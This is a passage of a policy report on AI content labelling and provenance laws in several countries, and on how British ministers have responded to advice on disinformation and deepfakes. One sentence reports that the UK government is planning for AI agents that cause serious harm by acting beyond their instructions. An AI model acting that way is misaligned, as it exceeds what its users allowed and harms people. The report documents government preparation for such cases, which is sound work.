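China, India and South Korea now require labels on AI content nationwide. The US federal government has dropped most of its earlier work on the subject and is trying to stop the states from regulating AI, although California has passed a marking law that requires more of platforms than Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does. Taiwan has focused more narrowly on online advertisements, and Canada is still deciding what to do.

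The Government of Canada's discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026) reviewed the Californian, European, South Korean and Chinese rules. It found limited evidence that they have made the public better at recognising AI content.

| Place | Who must act | What needs a mark or label | Who checks | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
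| California | AI companies now, platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027, device makers from 2028 | AI images, video and audio | State and local government lawyers | Little, since the first duties date from August 2026 |
| China | AI companies, platforms, app stores and users | AI text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | The internet regulator and other agencies | The regulator's counts of penalties |
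| India | Platforms and AI services | Realistic AI images, audio and video | Platforms, which risk losing legal immunity | Little |
| South Korea | AI companies | Output of generative AI | Science ministry | Little, with fines on hold until at least January 2027 |
| Taiwan | Large advertising platforms | Who placed and paid for an ad, and any AI likeness in it | Digital ministry | Fines, and a reported fall in scam ads |
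| Canada (proposed) | Large social networks | Realistic AI images, audio and video | A new commission | None, because the bill hasn't passed |

### Washington's change of direction

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to study ways of authenticating content and of marking and detecting AI output. The department's standards institute, NIST, published the results in November 2024 as *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a survey of techniques that placed no duties on companies. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its statement that the effectiveness of detecting AI-generated text "is subject to ongoing debate".

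The Federation wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to go further and advise platforms on how to show readers, within one click, where a passage came from. The timing was bad because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which the National Law Review describes as the start of a wider restructuring of policy. In June, the administration renamed the institute and refocused it on commercial standards and national security.

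In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US administration instructed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The stated reasons were that government policy must not interfere with free speech, and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

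Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* feared that the plan would push fairness and human rights out of the discussion. The outlet also notes that NIST wrote the framework through an open process, with several drafts and rounds of public comment. The framework is voluntary, so companies can still assess the risk of misinformation after the word is deleted, but reluctant companies now have one less reason to do so.

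### The free-speech argument for the cuts

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump signed another, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it, he accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext for pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech.

In February 2025 the US Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign information campaigns, saying that its predecessor had worked to silence Americans. The National Science Foundation ended grants for research on misinformation the same month.

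The complaint about pressure has some substance. Biden administration officials did contact platforms about particular posts, and a company that the government can regulate or sue may not feel free to ignore them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to these contacts because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government had caused the moderation they objected to, so it didn't decide whether the contacts were lawful.

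Critics of the cuts reply that the offices mostly watched foreign governments, and that somebody has to warn the public when a hostile state spreads a fake just before a vote. They also point out that the administration has used its power against people whose speech it dislikes. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over their work on platform regulation and online hate or disinformation.

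The worry that officials will pressure platforms is a good reason to publish their requests, or to forbid some of them. It is a much weaker reason to stop funding research or tracking foreign operations. It also has little bearing on signed records and watermarks, since neither requires an official to decide what is true.

### Deepfakes as evidence in court

According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the administration's Action Plan recognised malicious deepfakes as a threat to individuals, institutions and the justice system. It recommended that NIST turn Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme that evaluates deepfake detectors, into a formal guideline. It also recommended that the Justice Department issue guidance to federal agencies that decide cases themselves, asking them to explore a standard like Rule 901(c), a proposed addition to the Federal Rules of Evidence.

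Under the ordinary rule, a party who wants to show a video to a jury needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The proposed rule would add two steps.

1. A party who calls the video an AI fake must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Simply saying so won't do.
2. The other side must then show that the video is more likely than not authentic.

The first step is a sensible answer to the liar's dividend, because a defendant can't make extra work for the other side just by mentioning deepfakes. Signed records and timestamps would help with the second step. But a witness whose old phone didn't sign its recordings may struggle to meet the higher standard, even with a genuine recording. In 2025 the judges' committee that drafts the rules held the text in reserve instead of releasing it for public comment, partly because courts had seen few disputed deepfakes.

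Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. It doesn't require AI-made images to be marked as such.

### California's three dates

California's AI Transparency Act originally covered only AI companies. Assembly Bill 853, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, added three more groups and phased in the duties over several years. The California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, a civil-society group, sponsored the bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments on 5 September removed several of the duties the bill would have placed on platforms and device makers.

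- **2 August 2026.** AI companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer users the option of a visible one. They must also provide a free tool that detects their own output and shows the provenance data it finds, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains.
- **1 January 2027.** Large platforms must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users about it and let them inspect it. Sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly supply a system that leaves out the disclosures.
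- **1 January 2028.** Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in signed or hidden records for devices first produced for sale in the state from that date, and turn them on by default.

According to the National Law Review, the threshold for a large platform is two million monthly users, and the category includes search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services. Mayer Brown (2025) says a platform may show the details itself or send users to another company's website or app.

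From January, a large platform in California must not knowingly strip compliant provenance data from uploads where keeping it is technically feasible. This may be the most important duty, and the EU left it out. Most platforms stripped the data in every test described earlier. The companies run the same upload software almost everywhere, so a change made for California could easily spread, though a company could also limit it to Californian users. Platforms have some room to argue about what is "technically feasible", but they will find it hard to call keeping the data impossible if a competitor manages it.

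The law is weaker than Europe's in other respects, because it doesn't cover text or require visible labels on deepfakes. Not requiring visible labels may help the law survive court challenges, since American judges are suspicious of laws that force people to add words to their speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Requiring a hidden mark that describes the software, while leaving visible labels up to the user, is probably easier to defend.

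The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored one duty for a month would owe around $150,000, a negligible sum for the largest platforms unless a court counts every file separately.

The rule for model-hosting sites addresses a gap in the European rules, which may not require someone who publishes only a model's weights to mark anything. Its effect will depend on how the word "knowingly" is interpreted, because these sites host huge numbers of models uploaded by strangers.

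### Can Washington override the states?

The US Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. The main attempts to override them since then have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute.

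A US executive order signed on 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws deemed "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on its view that federal policy already displaces state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws in this way.

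ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning. But threats can weaken state laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any court had ruled.

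Congress could settle whether state AI laws stand. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan called for a version that leaves state laws in place where they are more protective, and her party will control the House from January.

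The bill would probably leave most of California's marking law in force, because the law's duties concern the origin of content rather than the dangers of a model, and many of them fall on platforms and device makers rather than AI developers. A broad reading of "transparency" could still make it unclear whether the law's duties for AI companies would stand.

### China's visible and hidden marks

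China has the most complete system for labelling AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025. These took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which specifies where and how to place the labels.

AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public, such as an imitation of someone's voice. They must also put a hidden mark in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code, a reference number for the item, and a statement that AI made it. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so much of the hidden marking can be lost as easily as other metadata.

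The platforms' job is to look for the mark in each upload and choose one of three labels:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden mark, but the uploader declares the use of AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

This is more honest than a single label because it shows viewers how strong the evidence is. But if a detector wrongly applies the third label to a genuine video of an official's misconduct, the official could cite the platform's label to deny the misconduct.

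Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a mark. A user can ask an AI company for a file without the visible label. The company must then explain the user's duties and keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the file.

In February 2026 the regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over half a million items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the regulator is enforcing the rules, but they don't measure what proportion of AI content carries a label. Measuring that would require test uploads of the kind researchers have run in Europe.

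### India and South Korea

India amended its IT rules on 10 February 2026, giving companies only ten days to comply. The rules cover images, audio and video that AI or other software has made or altered to look real, but not routine editing such as adjusting colours. Services that produce such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must not let anyone remove the label or the metadata.

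India requires social networks with more than five million registered users there to ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and to check the answer with technical measures. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic posts can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Losing immunity is a far bigger threat than California's fine, and it gives platforms a reason to label or delete posts when in doubt.

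The government softened one proposal. Its October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, which might have ruined many harmless images. The final rules require only that the label be prominent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer AI products and services to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to mark its output. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary output if the company also tells the user, but realistic deepfakes need a disclosure that people will clearly notice. The Act places no duty on people who merely use an AI tool to make a film or a fake, so South Korea has no equivalent to the EU's rules for deployers.

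The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the science ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The delay gives companies time to learn the rules, but observers will learn little in the first year about how companies behave when they face fines.

### Taiwan: from a text message to a statute

Taiwan is the clearest case of public advice becoming law. By early 2024, scammers were flooding its social networks with ads in which deepfakes of well-known business people recommended investments. The digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to invite people to discuss what to do.

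The organisers chose a group of volunteers that resembled the population. The 447 participants met online in small groups on 23 March 2024, using software developed at Stanford University that manages the discussion in place of a human moderator. They questioned experts and rated proposals before and after the discussions. There was broad support for making online platforms verify advertisers and take responsibility for scams they failed to stop.

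Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, less than four months later. Large advertising platforms must now verify who places and who pays for an ad, and show both names. The ad must also disclose any deepfake or AI-made likeness of a person. A platform that leaves up an ad it knows is fraudulent can share liability for the victims' losses.

The assembly was only one cause. The government was already working on fraud, and Taiwan had tightened its rules on investment advertisements in 2023. The assembly added evidence that a cross-section of the public would accept firm duties for platforms, which is useful to a minister facing complaints about censorship.

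In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) under the law for advertisements that lacked the required information. Tang has since credited the reforms with a fall of more than 90% in scam ads that impersonate people. But Tang championed the policy, and some scammers may have moved to private messages, so an independent count of victims' losses would be better evidence.

The law probably had a good chance of working because it targeted only advertisers. Platforms already take money from every advertiser, which gives them a practical way to check who each one is. Ordinary users can still post under a pseudonym.

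### Canada's answer so far

Canadian supporters of provenance want the government to lead by example. Cultural Policy Hub's *Content Provenance, the Media, and Democracy* (2026) describes an April workshop where people from the media, government, technology companies and civil society outlined a voluntary code. They suggested starting with major newsrooms and official data, and having federal and provincial departments sign their own reports. Governments would also require provenance features in the systems they buy, and journalism grants would help newsrooms pay for new equipment.

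Signing official data is cheap and easy to reverse, and it would help whenever someone circulates a forged government document. Officials at the workshop admitted that fakes had deceived their institutions many times.

The funding proposals are harder to assess. Participants suggested that organisations which ignore the code could lose access to grants and government contracts. For a small newspaper that depends on a grant, the code would not really be voluntary. These penalties would also let the government attach technical conditions to the press's income, although participants themselves warned that officials could misuse central control of provenance to silence people.

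Canada doesn't require anyone to disclose AI-generated content. The Government of Canada (2026) invited comments from 23 July to 23 September on whether it should, and left open who a requirement would apply to. According to its discussion paper, people may ignore labels if they are everywhere, or assume that anything unlabelled is real. The paper also describes how Meta's first AI labels appeared on photographs with minor retouching, which led to complaints and a change of policy.

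Replies to the consultation differed. The Canadian Bar Association favoured rules based on the level of risk over a label on every use of AI, according to CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, the law professor Geist (2026) wanted companies to disclose their safety policies, the works they use to train AI and governments' demands for user data.

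The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which is mainly about children's safety, on 10 June (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The bill, now before Parliament, would require large social networks to label synthetic images, video and audio that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. According to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, regulations would set the criteria, and networks would also have to label content they reasonably believe bots have amplified.

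The label for bot activity is unusual, and it comes closer than any marking rule to addressing AI swarms. But it will do little if platforms can't recognise swarms, and a platform that doesn't look hard may never form a reasonable belief that bots are active.

The bill wouldn't require AI companies to mark their output, so Canadian platforms would depend on marks required by Californian or European law. Geist argues that the bill doesn't fully deal with misleading synthetic content. For example, labels on social networks wouldn't reach fraud that uses forged documents or cloned voices on the phone. The discussion paper cites a KPMG survey in which nearly three-quarters of large Canadian businesses had lost between 1% and 5% of their annual profits to AI-powered fraud in a year, and much of it took these forms.

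By 5 December, the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked for explicit duties on recommendation systems and addictive design. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

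### When marking becomes a means of control

Marks that identify an AI system help viewers, but they also help the police if they can be traced to a person. China's hidden marks contain an item number and a provider code, and its law has long required people to register with online services under their real identities. With this information and the providers' records, investigators could trace a satirical video to the person who made it. The regulator that enforces the labels also polices political speech, so a missing label gives it another reason to remove a post.

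China has gone further with identity. Since July 2025, people have been able to register with a state system and log in to websites with a code instead of their name. Participation is officially voluntary, and the websites receive less information about their users. But the state can connect the code to the person, which the designers of personhood credentials try to prevent.

Rules on online content have caused problems in democracies too. India's amendments introducing AI labels also cut the time platforms have to remove content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. Digital rights groups warned that companies would delete content before examining the order. The government had already tried to create a unit to identify false claims about its own work, and platforms that left those claims up would have risked losing their legal immunity. The Bombay High Court struck down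 that plan in September 2024.

In December 2025, Taiwan used its anti-fraud law to order a one-year block on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. The government cited more than 1,700 fraud cases and the company's failure to respond to official requests. Opposition politicians called the order censorship. The fraud may well have justified it, but few people at the assembly on scam advertisements could have expected the assembly to lead to a block on an entire social network.

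In Canada, the risk is that Bill C-34, which would require labels on synthetic content, would also expand the collection of identity data. Social networks would have to bar users under 16 until a regulator approves their safety plans. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults by looking at their past activity, but people close to 16 would have to show photo ID or scan their face.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from one internet company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012, finding that it restricted anonymous speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

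## How has the British government received the advice?

British ministers have mostly agreed with their advisers about the dangers, but have rejected the main legal duties that advisers wanted for technology companies. They have refused to draft a law on generative AI platforms or to ban deepfakes of politicians. They have been more willing to reorganise the government. In 2026 they put one department in charge of "information resilience", announced a national centre against foreign disinformation and set up a taskforce on AI labels.

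### The 2020 report

Government scientists helped produce the 2020 report that defined epistemic security. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), says the centre produced the report with the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

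Seger and colleagues held a series of workshops on invented but plausible crises to look for outside threats and internal weaknesses that could stop a democracy from making a well-informed decision in time. The Covid-19 pandemic was a real example, because false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus were making it harder to organise a joint response. Some of the weaknesses they listed have little to do with forged media, such as insular groups that reject any information that challenges their views.

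The recommendations identified areas where more research and resources would probably help. Ministers can easily welcome such advice, but it is hard to tell later whether they followed it, because it doesn't specify a particular decision.

Three months earlier, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had made the sharper complaint that defence against Russian disinformation was a "hot potato" that no organisation saw as its job to lead, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). Several later advisers repeated the complaint.

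### Five recommendations and a short reply

The think tank Demos published Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) in February 2025. It blamed Britain's vulnerability on the move of communication online, weakened news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation, and made five recommendations:

1. Carry out a fresh analysis of the threats.
2. Make responsibility within government clearer.
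3. Update regulation and add to it where necessary.
4. Use media policy to increase the supply of information that democracy depends on.
5. Protect elections and candidates, for example with a mechanism for calling out suspected foreign influence and limits on political advertising.

In May an MP asked the Home Office whether the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce had assessed what a Demos report with the same main title meant for its policies. The MP gave a different subtitle and a publication date of November 2024, so the question may have concerned an earlier version. In *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, the minister, Jarvis (2025), answered that officials had "been in touch with Demos" to learn more and consider any implications. Jarvis added that the government was already building information resilience through laws such as the Online Safety Act, but didn't say whether the taskforce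 had made an assessment or commit the government to any action.

### The inquiry after Southport

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated online activity related to the 2024 riots and reported in July 2025. It heard that the website Channel3Now had mixed real police statements with a false name for the Southport attacker. Within an hour, 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name, in posts that X displayed nearly 3 million times.

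The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could reveal. One act protects the identity of suspects under 18, and another forbids publishing material that could prejudice a trial. Police and prosecutors discussed releasing the suspect's religious background, because people were attacking Muslims, but never did. Legal limits therefore caused part of the information gap that rumours filled, and watermarks or ranking rules could not have closed that part.

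The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. The act, which Parliament passed in 2023 and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, deals with illegal content and harm to children. Most false rumours are neither illegal nor aimed at children. The committee made many recommendations, including these:

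- a law requiring generative AI platforms to assess how far they could create or spread illegal, harmful or misleading content, and to report the risks to Ofcom
- automatic labels on AI-generated media, using metadata and visible watermarks "that cannot be removed"
- a duty on social networks to demote content that fact-checkers have found misleading, where it could do significant harm
- a new regulator for digital advertising, or wider powers for Ofcom, so that publishers of harmful falsehoods can't easily earn money from them
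- an annual government report on online misinformation, and a single owner for the work of tracking foreign campaigns.

The second recommendation can't be met, because anyone with editing software can crop or paint over a visible watermark. A requirement to mark content as robustly as the technology allows, like the EU's, would have been harder to dismiss.

The committee also found that the regulator and the government disagreed about the existing law. An Ofcom director told MPs that the legal position on chatbots was "not entirely clear". But the minister, Baroness Jones, told them the act "does cover generative AI" because Parliament had written it to be neutral about technology.

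Both were partly right. The act covers an AI service if users can share content with each other on it, if it searches more than one website, or if it produces pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things, and only answers one person from what it learned in training, seems to fall outside the act. Many chatbots now search the web, so the gap is probably shrinking. But bringing every chatbot under the act would do little about misleading answers, because the act doesn't forbid most misleading content.

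### The reply of October 2025

The government and Ofcom both replied on 17 October 2025. They rejected the calls for wider legal duties on misinformation, algorithms and online advertising, and argued that existing powers were enough, as MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reports.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), the replies agreed with many of the committee's conclusions. On generative AI, the government repeated that the Online Safety Act already regulated AI content and services, despite Ofcom's doubts. It accepted that advertising money encourages the spread of falsehoods, but promised only to keep the matter "under review".

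*Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, by another law firm, Wiggin, is blunter, calling the government's response "a classic of its genre", with plenty of discussion and few commitments. It says the government cited work by Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, as a reason not to legislate on generative AI. On advertising, ministers worried about undermining an industry that helps fund much of the creative economy.

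The fact-checking charity Full Fact accused the government of "leaving the public exposed", according to UKTN's *Government is leaving the public exposed to digital misinformation crisis* (2025). In May 2026 the committee asked ministers to revisit its report and introduce legislation in the new parliamentary session.

### Plans for a crisis

In early 2026, the advice shifted from general regulation to emergencies. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) presented the four imagined crises and seven priorities described earlier. The experts used red-teaming, in which participants play an adversary looking for weak points. National security planners use the same method, so officials probably found the work familiar.

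A month later the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Turing Institute centre that had helped to run those workshops, made a narrower request for an AI crisis strategy. It wanted clear protocols for what the government does when someone uses AI to mislead the public after an event such as a terrorist attack. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that CETaS's researchers thought the existing arrangements couldn't cope with the speed and scale of such a campaign.

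The government is now preparing an AI emergency plan, but for a different kind of emergency from the one that worried CETaS, in which the AI does exactly what its user asks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 12 October that officials were working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, for example by acting beyond their instructions. Narayan mentioned deepfakes as tools for fraud, humiliation and blackmail, but not as a source of confusion in a crisis.

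The same statement shows that the government can prepare for advanced AI quickly when the work involves its own systems. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. The statement contains no similar measure for official information. A department that can scan its code for weaknesses could presumably also digitally sign its announcements and rehearse its response to a faked one, which would be cheaper than most of what advisers have asked for.

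### From "hot potato" to national centre

In March 2026 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee recommended a national centre to counter disinformation from hostile states, after looking at those in France and Sweden. The government partially agreed, saying it would consider the idea alongside the Rycroft Review, an independent inquiry into foreign financial influence and interference in British politics.

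Three things happened before ministers changed their answer. The Rycroft Review concluded that Britain was already experiencing "information warfare" and that its defences were "worryingly weak". After a stabbing in Belfast, false claims and calls to action spread on social media, and violence followed. Andy Burnham also became prime minister.

In his first week Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run policy on both AI and online safety. The culture department took over online safety and became the lead for information resilience. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, by three analysts at the defence think tank RUSI, welcomed the change, mainly because the old department had to attract investment from the same companies it was supposed to confront. Critics thought the upheaval would waste time. The abolition also simplified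 less than it might seem to, since it removed only one of the seven departments that had shared responsibility for the subject.

The RUSI analysts argued that a lead department wasn't enough, and called for a dedicated unit to detect and assess threats and warn the public quickly. Demos made a broader appeal on 20 August. In Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), it said that Britain's information environment was becoming more vulnerable and that the new government needed to go beyond incremental steps. It wanted coordinated action across departments, support for trusted and local news, updated regulation, and less dependence on foreign technology and unaccountable companies. (By this time Demos had put "information resilience", the government's preferred phrase, in its subtitle.)

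In September Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information warfare by hostile states. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) was delighted. Its chair, Emily Thornberry, said it had recommended exactly this, and admitted she had thought Whitehall wasn't listening.

The announcement doesn't settle how much the centre will be able to do. Richard Foord, a committee member, repeated the committee's view that the centre should be open with the public, answer to Parliament and have its own legal basis. The centre's remit may also be too narrow. The Rycroft Review called the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant" to this problem, yet the centre's stated target is hostile states. When a rumour like the one after Southport starts, nobody knows for hours or days whether a foreign government is behind it. If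 the centre has to establish that before it can act, it will usually act too late.

Even after that, prosecutors would struggle to prove foreign interference online. It is an offence, but the RUSI analysts cite the Foreign Affairs Committee's finding that the bar for proving a foreign power's involvement is so high that hostile states can exploit it as a loophole.

### A taskforce on labels

The government has been slowest to answer the request for compulsory AI labels. When asked about mandatory watermarks in March 2026, the minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was still exploring whether technical solutions were feasible. Narayan also said that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, which is the general principle behind much of Britain's AI policy.

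The government eventually took up the labelling of AI content as part of copyright policy. A House of Lords committee studying AI and the creative industries had recommended common labelling standards that work across different systems, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. On 18 March two cabinet ministers wrote to MPs that they were starting work on labelling, digital replicas of people, creators' control over their work and help for independent artists, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The government was therefore treating labelling as a measure for musicians and illustrators, although the science committee had asked for it to protect the public in a crisis.

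The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *AI Labelling Taskforce* (2026), published on 8 December, lists the taskforce's 13 members. The chair is John Collomosse, a professor at the University of Surrey who also works for Adobe, one of C2PA's main backers. The vice chair, Mahlet Zimeta, has worked on data policy and consumer advocacy. The other eleven include people from the BBC, Meta, Spotify, the polling company Ipsos and two companies that make synthetic voices or video, ElevenLabs and Synthesia. The taskforce has no members from OpenAI, Google, TikTok or X.

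Five of the taskforce's 13 members work for companies that would have to follow any rules or could sell tools to help others follow them. They bring practical knowledge, but some have a reason to prefer mild recommendations or ones that favour a particular standard. The published membership and reports will let outsiders judge whether these interests influenced the recommendations.

The taskforce will consider how labels and provenance records can survive when people share or edit content, and who should be responsible for that, which is the weakest point in the European rules. If it concludes that platforms should keep the records, Britain would be closer to California than to the EU. The remit also acknowledges that labels have limits, which is consistent with the experiments on how readers misinterpret them.

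An interim report is due in January 2027. The final report is due in March, a year after the announcement and seven months after the EU's duties began. The taskforce can only advise, and the department says the government will still make the decisions on policy and legislation.

### Why ministers won't ban political deepfakes

The government rejected the science committee's main proposals in October 2025. That month, a fake video showed Conservative MP George Freeman, a member of the committee, defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

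Peers raised the case a year later in a House of Lords debate on the Representation of the People Bill, and several called for a ban on AI fakes of politicians and candidates. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika also described a fake video claiming that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, which Connolly won. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government refused the ban, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

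Mortimer explains that existing law rarely helps. The Online Safety Act would probably catch only sexual deepfakes. A politician can sue for defamation, but that is expensive, and the person behind the account is often anonymous. The act also made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, but only if the sender intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". Someone who fakes a defection may intend only political damage, which the offence doesn't cover.

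The government's reason is a good objection to making platforms automatically find and remove every political deepfake, because detectors and people both make many mistakes. It is a weaker objection to a criminal offence or a duty to act on complaints. Freeman knew whether he had joined Reform, and a court could have settled the matter with ordinary evidence rather than detection software.

Ministers could have made a better argument based on free speech. A ban would need an exception for satire, and officials could use a badly drafted ban against critics, as Chesney and Citron warned. A narrower rule might cover realistic fakes of candidates, published during a campaign without a label by someone who knows they are false.

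The bill does strengthen the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers and extend the rules on digital imprints, the notices that show who is behind online campaign material. Full Fact (2026) told MPs that these measures fell well short of the bill's own aims. An imprint helps voters when a party or registered campaigner publishes the material, but an anonymous forger will leave it out.

Full Fact adds that key amendments on media literacy and online safety failed because they were outside the bill's scope, so Parliament did not judge their merits. The Electoral Commission has also led a trial of software for detecting deepfakes. The RUSI analysts question how useful detection is without a way to get the fakes removed or to tell voters about them.

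### The case for restraint

Some of the advice has been to do less. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), a group of independent experts that the Online Safety Act required Ofcom to set up, reported on 13 October. It accepts that disinformation and misinformation pose real threats, but sees "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting". A society could eliminate disinformation and misinformation only with measures that would end its openness.

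The committee suggests replacing "disinformation" and "misinformation" with "deceptions" and "mistakes". Asking what Ofcom is doing about misinformation then seems odd, because it means asking what a regulator is doing about people's mistakes online. The committee prefers to start from particular harms to particular people, such as fraud and foreign interference, and it respectfully quotes the warnings of MI6 and the Rycroft Review.

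The draft bill of 2021 included both the committee and powers for Ofcom over content that was legal but harmful to adults, which the government expected to include some false information. Ministers removed those powers in late 2022 and kept the committee. Ofcom therefore has a statutory committee to advise it on false information, but little power to regulate it.

The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, told the science committee that many of the fears behind its inquiry were exaggerated or unfounded, and cited research that describes them as a moral panic. It warned against using legislation as a blunt tool for a complicated social problem that might not be significant.

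The group's argument about persuasion has decent support, since the measured effects of AI on political opinion in ordinary use are small. Its argument is weaker for emergencies, because a rumour can do damage without changing the average voter's mind if it reaches a few hundred people who are already angry and includes a place to meet.

The science committee tried to respect the free-speech argument but didn't fully succeed. One of its principles is that neither the government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth", but a law requiring platforms to demote whatever fact-checkers find misleading would give fact-checkers that role. Labels, signed records and faster official statements avoid this problem.

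The sharpest British dispute is about the government monitoring online posts. In 2019 the government created a unit to look for false information online, especially from foreign states, and in 2023 renamed it the National Security Online Information Team. The unit analyses public posts and discusses countermeasures with platforms. Critics, including the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch and the Free Speech Union, objected that it had monitored lawful political speech with little oversight.

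Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked to supervise the unit, and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked for an independent review of the unit's work. The government rejected the review, arguing that the unit's remit had changed, and Baroness Jones told MPs that ministers were already accountable for the unit. The science committee called the unit an important tool but wanted it to have a legal basis and outside scrutiny.

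The new national centre will face the same difficulty on a larger scale. People who believe a foreign lie repeat it, so a centre that tracks Russian stories will also collect posts by British citizens who have done nothing wrong. This is probably the best argument for giving the centre a statute and an independent overseer from the start, which both its supporters and its critics have reason to want.

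### What the accepted advice had in common

The outcomes line up fairly well with who would have had to change.

| Advice | Who would have to change | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer responsibility and a national centre | Government | Lead department named, centre announced |
| Independent review of the monitoring unit | Government | Refused |
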